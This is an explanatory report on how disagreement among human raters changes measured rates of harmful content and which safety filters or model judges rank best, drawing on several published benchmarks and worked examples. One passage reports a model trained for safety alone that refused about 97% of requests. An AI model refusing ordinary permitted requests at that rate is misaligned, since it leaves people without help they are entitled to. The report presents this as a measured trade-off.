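Disagreement can change which safeguard looks best when one stops more clear harms and the other stops more contested items. The choice then depends on how much weight contested items get. A safeguard that does better on both will usually look better however strict the raters are, even if the exposure rates change a lot. There is little direct evidence on how often disagreement changes the ranking of real safeguards.

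Suppose the platform with 100,000 exposures, of which 100 are clearly harmful and 400 are contested, has to choose between two filters. Filter A lets through 10 clear harms and 360 contested items. Filter B lets through 40 clear harms and 160 contested items. Let w be the average value that the labelling process gives a contested item, with a clear harm counting as 1. The harmful exposures that remain are:

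A: 10 + 360w

B: 40 + 160w

The totals are equal when 200w = 30, or w = 0.15. A is better below that weight, and B is better above it. The table uses the weights from the earlier binomial calculation, in which 30% of raters call each contested item harmful.

| Rule | w | Harmful exposures with A | Harmful exposures with B | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | 0 | 10 | 40 | A |
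| Majority of seven | 0.126 | 55 | 60 | A |
| Majority of five | 0.163 | 69 | 66 | B |
| Majority of three | 0.216 | 88 | 75 | B |
| Mean of soft labels | 0.300 | 118 | 88 | B |
| Any one of five | 0.832 | 309 | 173 | B |

Moving from five raters per item to seven changes the winner, although the filters, the content and the population of raters are the same.

The comparison depends only on the items that the filters treat differently. Let aᵢ be 1 if A lets exposure i through and 0 if A blocks it, let bᵢ be the same for B, and let yᵢ be the label. Then:

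rate with A − rate with B = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)yᵢ

If both filters block an item or both let it through, aᵢ − bᵢ is zero, so the item's label doesn't affect the gap between their rates. If another thousand items that both filters let through were labeled harmful, each rate would rise by one percentage point and the gap would stay the same.

Labelling only the items on which the filters differ can save a lot of work. Suppose B misses every clear harm that A misses, and A misses every contested item that B misses. The filters then differ on 30 clear harms and 200 contested items. Fifty raters could label all 230 with 11,500 labels, while labelling every exposure would take five million. Those 11,500 labels would be enough to choose a filter, though not to estimate either filter's harmful exposure rate.

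### When one panel labels everything

When a majority of a five-member panel decides what is harmful, the expected gap is only 2.6 exposures in 100,000. If a new panel judged each of those 200 contested items, A would come out ahead by chance more than a quarter of the time.

When the same five people label everything, the result depends on how many of them are strict. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that three in ten raters are strict and flag every contested item, while the rest flag none. Under majority vote, B looks better only if the panel includes at least three strict raters, so A looks better for 84% of panels. Under the mean of soft labels, B looks better if there is even one strict rater, because w is then at least 0.2, and this is true of 83% of panels.

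For about two-thirds of panels, those with one or two strict members, the two rules select different filters from the same labels. The expected majority rate still slightly favours B, because the few panels that prefer B do so by 170 exposures, while the others prefer A by only 30. A company that hires one panel will therefore probably get a majority rate that favours A, even though the average over all panels favours B.

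### Blocking too much

So far the comparison has left out the downside of blocking harmless material. Blocking a contested item is correct if the item is harmful and a mistake if it is not. Filter A blocks 90 clearly harmful items and 40 contested ones, and filter B blocks 60 and 240. Suppose neither blocks anything clearly harmless. As before, the policy team considers the contested items harmless and users consider them harmful.

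| | A, policy team's standard | B, policy team's standard | A, users' standard | B, users' standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 26% | 60% |
| Precision | 69% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| F1 | 78% | 30% | 41% | 75% |

Published comparisons of filters often use F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity and is high only when both are high. It equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of harmful ones. Here A has a much higher F1 than B by one standard and a much lower one by the other.

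People who agree on every label can still prefer different filters if they disagree about the cost of mistakes. Let c be the cost of blocking a harmless item, relative to the cost of letting through a clear harm. A contested item now costs w if a filter lets it through and c(1 − w) if the filter blocks it. The crossover moves to:

w = (0.15 + c) / (1 + c)

If c is 0.1, the crossover rises to about 0.23. A is then better under a majority of three as well as five, although B is still better on the mean of soft labels. If c is 0.25, the crossover is 0.32 and A is better on the mean too. Someone who worries about censorship and someone who worries about abuse could therefore agree that 30% of people find a post harmful and still choose different filters.

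### A stable order with an unstable rate

In a test of AI models' replies about disability, the harm rate depended heavily on how disputed replies were treated, but the models' ranking did not. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) wrote 175 prompts with disabled people and specialists in provoking model failures. They collected replies from three models and had two of four raters with experience of disability label each of the 525 replies. Agreement was low (average Cohen's kappa 0.31), and raters disagreed about 143 replies (27%). A fifth rater settled these, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe.

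Of the replies on which both raters agreed, 17.5% were harmful. Including the fifth rater's decisions raised the figure to 23.6%. The published percentages imply the following counts out of 175 replies per model.

| Model | Agreed harmful | Disputed | Rate if no disputed reply counts | Rate using the fifth rater | Rate if every disputed reply counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32 | 51 | 18% | 32% | 47% |
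| Grok-3 | 22 | 46 | 13% | 23% | 39% |
| Phi-4 | 13 | 46 | 7% | 16% | 34% |

The rates more than double between the lowest and highest weights for disputed replies, but the models stay in the same order. Llama had both the most agreed harms and the most disputed replies, so no single weight for disputed replies could make its rate lower than the others. Grok and Phi had equal numbers of disputed replies, so a common weight raises both rates equally. Filters A and B switch order as the weight changes because each is better on a different kind of item.

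The models' order could still have changed if the fifth rater had judged one model's disputed replies much more harshly than another's. For example, Phi would have looked worse than Llama if all of Phi's disputed replies had counted as harmful and none of Llama's had. This is one reason to hide the model's name from raters, as Kim and colleagues did. The fifth rater specialised in provoking model failures and had no personal experience of disability. According to Kim and colleagues, this person flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the harm.

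Kim and colleagues found much closer agreement when all four raters scored the prompts, rather than the replies, from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Some raters were stricter overall, with median scores ranging from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically (rank correlation 0.99). This agreement on prompt categories did not extend to individual replies. Prompts about erasure, where a model ignores a disability that matters to the situation, averaged 4.55, yet agreement on replies in that category was low (kappa 0.18).

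Raters can also disagree about which safeguard is best when they rank the categories in the same order. In this invented example, both raters consider dangerous advice worse than pity, but they score pity differently.

| | Dangerous advice | Pity | Value of preventing two cases of dangerous advice | Value of preventing four cases of pity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 4 |

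Rater 1 would choose the safeguard that prevents pity, and rater 2 would choose the one that prevents dangerous advice. Both raters rank the categories in the same order, but the choice also depends on how far apart each rater places them and how many cases of each a safeguard prevents.

### Experts, crowdworkers and six-model rankings

Two groups of raters can disagree about many individual items and still rank AI models identically. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed half the time, so the "expert view" often depended on a rule for breaking ties. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts.

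The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons, counting "tie" as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. For 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the groups were the benchmark's creators and recruited experts, the figures were 30.5% and 8.5%. In both collections, the two groups ranked all six models in the same order.

Opposite verdicts can cancel out in an average, as missed and amplified harm can, but here they cancelled only partly. Using crowdworkers instead of experts changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. The difference between two models' changes had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so models closer together than that could easily swap places in the ranking. Jha calculates that two models in the MultiPref ranking, which were only 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping.

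Jha estimates that changing the raters would have a 28% chance of displacing at least one model in a ranking of six, and an 86% chance in a ranking of ten. The calculation spaces the models evenly over the same range of win rates. With ten models, neighbours are about 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair has roughly a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. With 20 models, a displacement is almost certain.

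These probabilities are rough. A ranking is at least as likely to change as any pair within it, so the 38% for one pair and the 28% for the ranking must rest on different assumptions. The 28% assumes equal gaps of 4.0 points between neighbours, but four of the five real gaps were under 3 points. Using the real gaps in the same formula gives about 60%. Resampling the comparisons also gave 28%, but that method keeps much of the observed difference between the two groups, so it measures something slightly different. Still, adding models to a ranking brings them closer together, which makes swaps more likely.

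The share of the 10,461 comparisons with opposite winners also depended on the tie-breaking rule, ranging from 2.5% to 29.8%. Most of the rules didn't change the ranking of the six models, but one changed the positions of four.

These labels record which answer people preferred, not which was harmful, and disagreements about harm may be less likely to cancel out. In the DICES study, for example, the in-house experts were nearly always stricter when they disagreed with the mixed panel. Such one-sided disagreement would change the rate a great deal, but it would change a ranking of safeguards only if the disputed conversations were more common with one safeguard than with another.

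### Tests on real filters

The most direct test would be to run two filters on the same traffic, have several panels label the items the filters treated differently, and check whether the panels preferred different filters. The closest published evidence is *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), which scored filters for AI chatbots against strict, moderate and loose versions of the same labels.

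The benchmark has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies. A language model proposed a severity level for each item, from benign to extreme, and trained annotators checked and corrected it. The strict standard treats everything above benign as unsafe. The moderate standard also allows low-severity items, and the loose standard allows low- and moderate-severity items. The table gives existing filters' F1 scores on the prompts at their usual settings. The last row gives the score of a filter that flags everything, for comparison.

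| Filter | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 82.6 | 71.4 | 54.8 |
| BingoGuard | 81.0 | 79.1 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard | 79.0 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode | 58.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 48.3 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard's strict mode falls from first place among the real filters to last as the standard loosens. BingoGuard is first or second by every standard, so a company unsure of its own standard has good reason to choose it. The scores are comparable only within a column, because half of the prompts are unsafe by the strict standard but only a quarter by the loose one, and a high F1 is harder for the same filter to achieve when fewer prompts are unsafe.

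A company could adjust a filter to its own standard before comparing it with others. Ding and colleagues did this by choosing a new threshold for each filter under each standard, and they gave general-purpose models such as GPT-5 a description of the standard to follow. Even with these adjustments, the highest-scoring of the eight existing systems tested on replies changed with the standard. It was BingoGuard under the strict standard, a filter trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset under the moderate one, and Qwen3Guard under the loose one. BingoGuard led by less than 0.3 points under the strict standard, so another sample might produce a different order.

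Ding and colleagues' filter, FlexGuard, had the highest score in all of these comparisons after they tuned its thresholds. It gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100, and the user chooses the threshold. A filter that ranks items well by severity could therefore remain the best choice as the standard changes. However, the team wrote the severity guidelines for both the benchmark and the filter's training, which may have given FlexGuard an advantage.

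The benchmark is only partial evidence about human disagreement because each item has one final severity level. The three standards apply different cut-offs to that level, so they represent differences in raters' thresholds but not in what raters consider harmful. The items also come from test sets, not a random sample of exposures, so the results cannot show how often the choice of filter would change on a live service.

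### A class for controversial content

Qwen3Guard's developers tried to account for disagreement by giving the filter two modes, strict and loose. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or on which application's rules apply. Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe.

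Models, rather than people, determined which items were "controversial". The team split its training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples. The models trained on one half then labelled the other, and items that the strict and lenient models labelled differently became "controversial". The label therefore marks items near a boundary that the models learned. Many of these items may also divide people, but the report includes no test of this.

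The better mode depends on the test set. The table gives F1 scores for prompts from Aegis, which has a stricter policy, and from OpenAI's moderation dataset, which is more permissive.

| Filter | Aegis | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.3 | 82.1 |

The ranking of these four reverses exactly from one dataset to the other. The Qwen Team attributes such differences to inconsistent safety policies. The prompts also differ, so this comparison isolates the effect of the labels less well than Ding and colleagues' benchmark does.

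Qwen3Guard's lead over other filters also depends on the choice of mode. Its reported average on seven sets of English prompts is 90.0, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best of the other filters. The Qwen Team calculated that average using whichever mode scored higher on each set. The average would be 86.2 with strict mode throughout and 86.3 with loose mode, both slightly below PolyGuard. Switching modes is reasonable for a company that knows which policy it wants to enforce, but one that has not decided could not count on the higher score.

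The team found that policies differed more over prompts than over replies. The team suggests that some datasets allow borderline prompts because the model may still answer safely, while others block them before the model answers. If so, two raters could agree on how dangerous a prompt is and still disagree about whether a filter should block it.

Another experiment in the report shows that a stable ranking may not settle a decision. The team trained a small language model in two ways. One rewarded only safety, while the other also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals. Two automated judges then scored the replies for safety.

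| Version, without step-by-step reasoning | Safe, Qwen3-235B as judge | Safe, WildGuard as judge | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Trained for safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Trained for safety and helpfulness | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

Both judges ranked the three versions in the same order, but their labels gave different estimates of how much safety the more helpful version lost in avoiding most of the refusals. The loss was 1.9 percentage points by WildGuard's labels and 13.2 points by Qwen3-235B's. A developer might accept the smaller loss but not the larger one.

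### Choosing a model judge

Choosing a model judge raises the same problem, because the usual test is how well its labels match people's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* examines items for which more than one rating is reasonable. In most studies, raters must choose one option even if they think both "toxic" and "not toxic" are defensible. People and models may then choose differently even if they would accept the same options. Raters can instead select every option they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen using single answers performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using these multiple-option answers.

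A judge that scores higher at matching the majority label does not always score higher at matching the full spread of opinion. The two measures can therefore rank the same judges differently.

An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* includes a case study with online comments. A comment counts as toxic if at least half of raters would accept that label. The data recorded only one answer per rater for each comment, so the researchers had to assume how many raters who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. The table shows the share of comments that each of two judges correctly allowed or removed under different assumptions.

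| Share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Which judge is better changes between 20% and 30%. Mistral Small's results fit a judge that calls nearly every comment toxic, since such a judge becomes more accurate as more comments count as toxic. Both models are now old, but the same reversal could happen with any pair of one strict and one lenient judge. Raters' single answers cannot show which assumption is right, but asking raters whether they would accept more than one label would replace the assumption with data.

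In the study's simulations, raters' random mistakes usually affected the choice of judge less than these forced choices did. A mistake in the human labels affects every judge's score, so it often leaves the judges' order unchanged. The same mistakes substantially changed the estimated share of toxic content, so human error can make that estimate unreliable even when it has little effect on the comparison between judges.

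A judge may also agree more with one group of people than another. Jha tested three openly available models on the MultiPref comparisons, and all three agreed more often with crowdworkers than with experts. In Jha's planned main analysis, which used all the comparisons, the gaps were 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, and two of the three might have been due to chance. The gaps were 3.7 to 6.9 points when Jha counted only comparisons in which the model's judgment stayed the same after the two replies were swapped. The cause is unknown. Jha originally suggested that noisy labels had hidden part of a larger effect, but the gap was smallest for the most consistent judge, which counts against that explanation.

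The answer format mattered more than the choice between experts and crowdworkers. When Jha changed only the required output format, one model gave the same verdict on 47% of comparisons. A preference for the crowd's view could still change which safeguard looks best when two are close. If contested items had a weight of 0.2 under crowdworkers' labels and 0.1 under experts' labels, the crowd would choose filter B and the experts would choose filter A. A judge that closely followed the crowd would also choose B, and checking it only against crowdworkers would not reveal that experts disagreed.

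## Should a safety claim give a distribution instead of one number?

Most safety claims should give both a single rate and a distribution. A company can base a decision on one rate, but it should also say whose judgement that rate represents and show how much the rate would change under other reasonable judgements. One number is enough for a narrow claim, such as how often people saw posts that broke a written rule, if trained raters apply the rule consistently.

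### Five kinds of spread

"Distribution" can mean several things here. Suppose the platform's 100,000 exposures, of which 100 are clearly harmful and 400 are contested, are a random sample of a month's traffic. Each of 100 members of the public labels 5,000 exposures, so every exposure gets five labels. Thirty of the raters are strict and flag every contested exposure they see, while the other 70 flag none of them. Ten of the raters belong to a religious minority, and six of those ten are strict. As before, the policy team considers the contested exposures harmless, and the users who saw them consider them harmful. The mean of the soft labels is 0.22%.

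| Kind of spread | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Sampling error: rates that other samples of exposures would probably give | 0.20% to 0.24% |
| Spread across raters: the rate each would report alone | 0.10% for 70 raters, 0.50% for 30 |
| Rates by group | 0.34% for the minority, 0.21% for everyone else |
| Rates by reference standard | 0.10% for the policy team, 0.50% for the users |
| Contested share | 0.40% of exposures |

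If a company published a rate of 0.22%, plus or minus 0.02 percentage points, that margin would account only for which exposures were sampled. No rater who labelled the whole sample would report a rate within it, so the figure would make the measurement of harm seem more precise than it is. Sampling ten times as many exposures would narrow the margin but would not change the other four rows.

Meta's range for nudity on Instagram probably had this limitation. If reviewer training explains the later rise, as Meta has said, the old range cannot have allowed for the difference between the old and new labels.

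Some published ranges allow for disagreement. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) estimates how much of the widely viewed content about public affairs on six platforms is false or misleading. Fact-checkers in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain labelled about 500 relevant posts per platform in each country, and a second fact-checker independently labelled a random fifth of them. The two chose the same category 85% of the time, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. To calculate the ranges, the researchers resampled the posts 1,000 times. Each time, they also changed some of the labels that nobody had double-checked, at the same rate that discussion had changed the double-checked ones. In Slovakia, for example, 56 of 68 "abusive" labels had stayed the same after discussion, so an unchecked "abusive" label had an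 18% chance of changing.

The estimate for false or misleading posts on TikTok was 25.0%, with a range of 22.6% to 27.5%. Sampling error alone would give roughly 22.8% to 27.2%, so disagreement between two trained colleagues added little. The definition of harm mattered far more, since adding abusive posts and "borderline" posts, which support a misleading narrative without making a false claim, raised the figure to 43.2%. The wider definition also moved X from slightly below YouTube (10.6% against 12.3%) to above it (31.8% against 27.0%).

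Rates also varied by country. TikTok's was between 8% and 12% in Poland but about 39% in France. Each country had its own posts and its own fact-checkers, so these figures don't show how much of the variation came from the content and how much from the fact-checkers' judgement.

### Whose judgement disappears?

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) argue against reducing several people's labels to a single "gold standard". They call their alternative data perspectivism. In its weak form, researchers collect many opinions but still settle on one label per item. In its strong form, they keep all the labels when they train and test a model.

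The weak form can still remove most of the disagreement. One method that Basile and colleagues list collects at least 12 labels per item and discards items without a statistically significant majority. This may produce clean training data, but it would distort an exposure rate. With 12 raters, a significant majority requires at least 10 to agree. In the example, random panels of 12 would reach that majority on only about a quarter of the contested exposures, nearly always for "harmless". The other 300 or so would drop out of the sample, and the rate would fall to 0.10%.

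Xu and Jurgens point out that pooling labels is a choice about values as well as a technical step, because consensus labels can erase minority views. The arithmetic of an average shows how. If group g makes up a share w of the panel and reports a rate θ, then:

overall rate = Σ w_g θ_g

In the example, the published rate is 0.1 × 0.34% + 0.9 × 0.21%, or 0.22%. Members of the minority report about 60% more harm than everyone else, but leaving them off the panel would lower the published rate by only about 0.01 percentage points.

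Giving each group equal weight would raise the rate to 0.27%. But if an analyst then split the majority into two similar groups, the equally weighted rate would drop to 0.25% even though nobody's opinion had changed. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn about this effect in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on AI and human disagreement. They also describe a hypothetical case in which 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size choose an answer. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. A model judge could similarly match a platform's overall harm rate while being wrong about the rate for each group.

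Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with different values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three versions in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. An Overton pluralistic model presents the full range of reasonable answers, a steerable model can adopt a particular perspective, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

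For measuring harm, their most useful idea is a "jury-pluralistic" benchmark, which records each juror's score separately and then combines the scores with an explicit rule. One family of rules is:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the score from juror i, n is the number of jurors, and α sets how much extra weight low scores receive. When α is 0, W is the ordinary mean. As α approaches 1, W approaches the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score. Suppose two jurors score one chatbot reply 0.9 and 0.4 for acceptability, and both give another reply 0.62. The first reply scores higher when α is 0 (0.65 to 0.62), but the second scores higher when α is 1 (0.62 to 0.60). Anyone who has the separate scores can check whether a different α would change the result. The method assumes that a score of 0.4 means the same to both jurors, and Sorensen and colleagues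 recognise that this may be false.

### Five objections

A company deciding whether to release a model needs a threshold, and it can set one for a distribution. Suppose the limit is 0.25%. The platform in the example passes if the limit applies to the mean of 0.22%, but fails if at least 90% of raters would have to report a rate below the limit, because 30% would report 0.50%. If a new safeguard lowers the rate by every standard and has no drawbacks, the company can adopt it without deciding whose standard is right. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. Filters A and B in the earlier comparison could not be ranked this way, because each was better on a different kind of item.

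Another objection is that a written policy is a legitimate standard, so a rater who departs from it is wrong. This is correct when the claim is about the policy. Wei and colleagues consider platforms' own rules practical for European reporting because companies have already turned them into instructions for moderators. Measuring against those rules also tests whether moderation does what the company intended. Illegal content is harder to measure because someone must first turn legal definitions into guidelines that people without legal training can apply.

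A company that counts violations should publish the result as a violation rate, because the policy argument does not justify calling it a rate of harm. It should also report how much its raters differ, because people can disagree even when a correct answer presumably exists. For example, Basile and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.25 for agreement in grading ovarian cancer slides.

Rates for small groups are noisy. In the example, with six strict raters out of ten, the 95% interval for the minority's rate runs from about 0.2% to 0.45%, which includes the majority's 0.21%. With 60 strict raters out of 100, it would run from 0.30% to 0.38%. A company can publish each group's size beside its rate, or recruit more raters from small groups. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest statistical models that stabilise small groups' estimates using data from other groups. The company would then have to state the model's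 assumptions, because such models can also shrink real differences between groups.

Predicting the missing opinions with software would be cheaper, but the predictions may be worst for the people whose views are most likely to disappear. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested several kinds of model that predict individual raters' labels. The models generally did better for raters who tended to agree with others. They did not do significantly better for raters who had supplied more labels, so collecting more labels from each dissenter may not improve the predictions.

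Accuracy can also give false reassurance. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) examined 11 hate speech detection models and found that some predicted labels from minority groups accurately but with low confidence.

General-purpose language models may understate how widely opinions vary. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in the United States, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions match. For the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the distance rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after. It also rose in the other model families they tested. These models are now old and the questions were not about labelling harm, but a company that wants to use a model judge to estimate the spread of opinion should first compare its estimates with people's judgments.

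A more serious objection to group rates is that they encourage stereotypes. Xu and Jurgens warn that sorting raters into demographic groups can reinforce the boundaries between groups and hide the variation within them. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which applies perspectivism to political science, criticises existing work for largely reducing disagreement to one demographic or social dimension. In the example, four of the ten minority raters are lenient, and 24 of the 30 strict raters belong to the majority, so calling strictness "the minority's view" would misdescribe both groups. A company can avoid this problem by publishing the spread across individual raters, which requires no demographic categories. Group rates are easier to justify when the claim is about a group, such as how often its members encounter abuse aimed at them.

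Finally, publishing several numbers lets people quote selectively. A critic of TikTok could quote Science Feedback's 43% and the company could quote the 25%, and both would be accurate. Choosing the headline definition before labelling begins, and keeping it from one period to the next, would limit this. Publishing one number does not prevent selection either, because a company could calculate the rate in several ways and release only the lowest. Readers would find this harder to detect.

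### Who should decide?

The right judge depends on the claim.

| Claim | Suitable judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Few views break the platform's rules | The policy owner, through trained raters | The rules may leave out things that hurt people |
| Replies about suicide risk are safe | Clinicians | They disagree, and may not know the user's history |
| Few teenagers receive unwanted sexual images | The teenagers themselves | Answers depend on memory and wording |
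| Posts rarely demean a particular group | Members of that group | They disagree, and samples are often small |
| Most of the public would accept these replies | A representative panel | A majority can outvote the people most affected |

A reply may need more than one judge. Suppose a chatbot answers a teenager with an eating disorder. A clinician can better judge whether the advice was dangerous, the teenager knows whether it was humiliating, and a policy rater can check whether it broke the company's rules. An average of these three judgments would have no clear meaning, so the company should report them separately.

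Sorensen and colleagues describe choosing a jury either to represent a population or to give more seats to people who face extra harassment. Both are defensible, but a company that gives extra seats to one group can no longer present the unweighted result as public opinion. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish between describing what people believe and deciding how a system should act on it. A panel can establish that 30% of people object to a post, but that figure alone is not enough to decide whether to remove it. Someone responsible for the service has to make that decision, and should explain it under their own name instead of attributing it to the panel.

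### What companies and regulators disclose

OpenAI disclosed the professions of the clinicians who reviewed its models' replies about mental health and how often they agreed, but it gave no agreement rate for its estimates of users' distress. Its forecasts for GPT-5.6 are based on automated labels.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, grades AI systems overall and for each type of hazard. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them private, and a group of fine-tuned safety models evaluates the replies. The technical paper lists uncertainty in this evaluator as a limitation. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, version 1.0 compares a system's number of violations with those of several reference models. This should cancel some errors, since an evaluator that is too strict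 will also find more violations in the reference models' replies. The errors will not cancel if the tested system gives many more contested replies than the reference models do. The hazard grades help a buyer see where a system fails, but they do not show how many people would dispute that it failed.

Meta has disclosed when reviewer training changed a rate, and Google warns that broader guidelines would raise YouTube's rate. Wei and colleagues knew of only three companies that published prevalence figures in 2024 (Facebook, YouTube and Snap) and described Facebook's exact method as unclear.

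Under a 2023 draft of the reporting templates for the EU's Digital Services Act, providers would report only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate" for automated moderation, and the draft did not specify whose labels to use as the standard. A filter can have a high accuracy rate and still miss most toxic content. Wei and colleagues tested a simple keyword filter on about 1.7 million news comments, and it was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

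Outsiders could test a platform's claim by applying another standard to the same exposures, but they would need a random sample. Science Feedback requested samples from all six platforms under the Act. Only LinkedIn supplied one, while TikTok and YouTube gave researchers access to search tools. For the other three, the team had to build its own collection from keyword searches.

### A specimen report

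Basile and colleagues recommend disclosing the number of raters, their expertise, pay and working conditions, the quality checks, the level of agreement and the method of combining labels. Wu and Bodhwani add the population the raters represent and, for any group result, the size of the group and the uncertainty of the result. A company could fit most of this into a short table.

In the running example, the number of split exposures is lower than the true number of contested ones because five raters will sometimes all agree on a contested exposure by chance. Of the 400 contested exposures, the five raters would unanimously pass about 67 and unanimously flag one, so the company would see a split on the remaining 332.

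| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Headline rate | 0.22% of exposures in one month |
| Standard | Raters' own opinion of whether the item is harmful |
| Panel | 100 adults, recruited at random from the public; 5,000 exposures each |
| Rule | Mean of soft labels, five labels per exposure |
| Margin for the choice of exposures | 0.20% to 0.24% |
| Margin for the choice of exposures and raters | 0.18% to 0.26% |
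| Spread across raters | About 0.10% for 70 raters and 0.50% for 30 |
| Agreement | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 |
| Split exposures | 332 (0.33%); the panel was unanimous that another 101 were harmful |
| Religious minority | 0.34%, from only 10 raters; 95% interval about 0.2% to 0.45% |
| Same labels, majority of five | 0.17% |
| Other standards | 0.10% for the policy team; 0.50% for the users who saw the items |
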